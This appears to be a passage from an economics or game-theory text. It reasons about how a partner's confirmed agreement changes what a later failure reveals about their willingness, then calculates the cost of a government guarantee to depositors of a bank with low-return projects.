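Suppose the agent gets its partner to confirm that it has received and understood the plan to use A. A willing partner would then send the wrong file only 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because of a fault. If the wrong file arrives, an agent that started from even odds that the partner was willing should put the chance of an honest mistake at about 5 per cent, which is below the threshold of one in seven. The confirmation makes the next failure much stronger evidence that the partner is unwilling, but only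 if both agents are working from the same version of the plan.

Treating a real conflict as a misunderstanding also has costs. In the example of the bank whose projects return only $1.20, a government that guaranteed $1.81 to each of the 75 patient depositors would owe them $136. The bank would have $81.60, so the government would have to pay the remaining $54.
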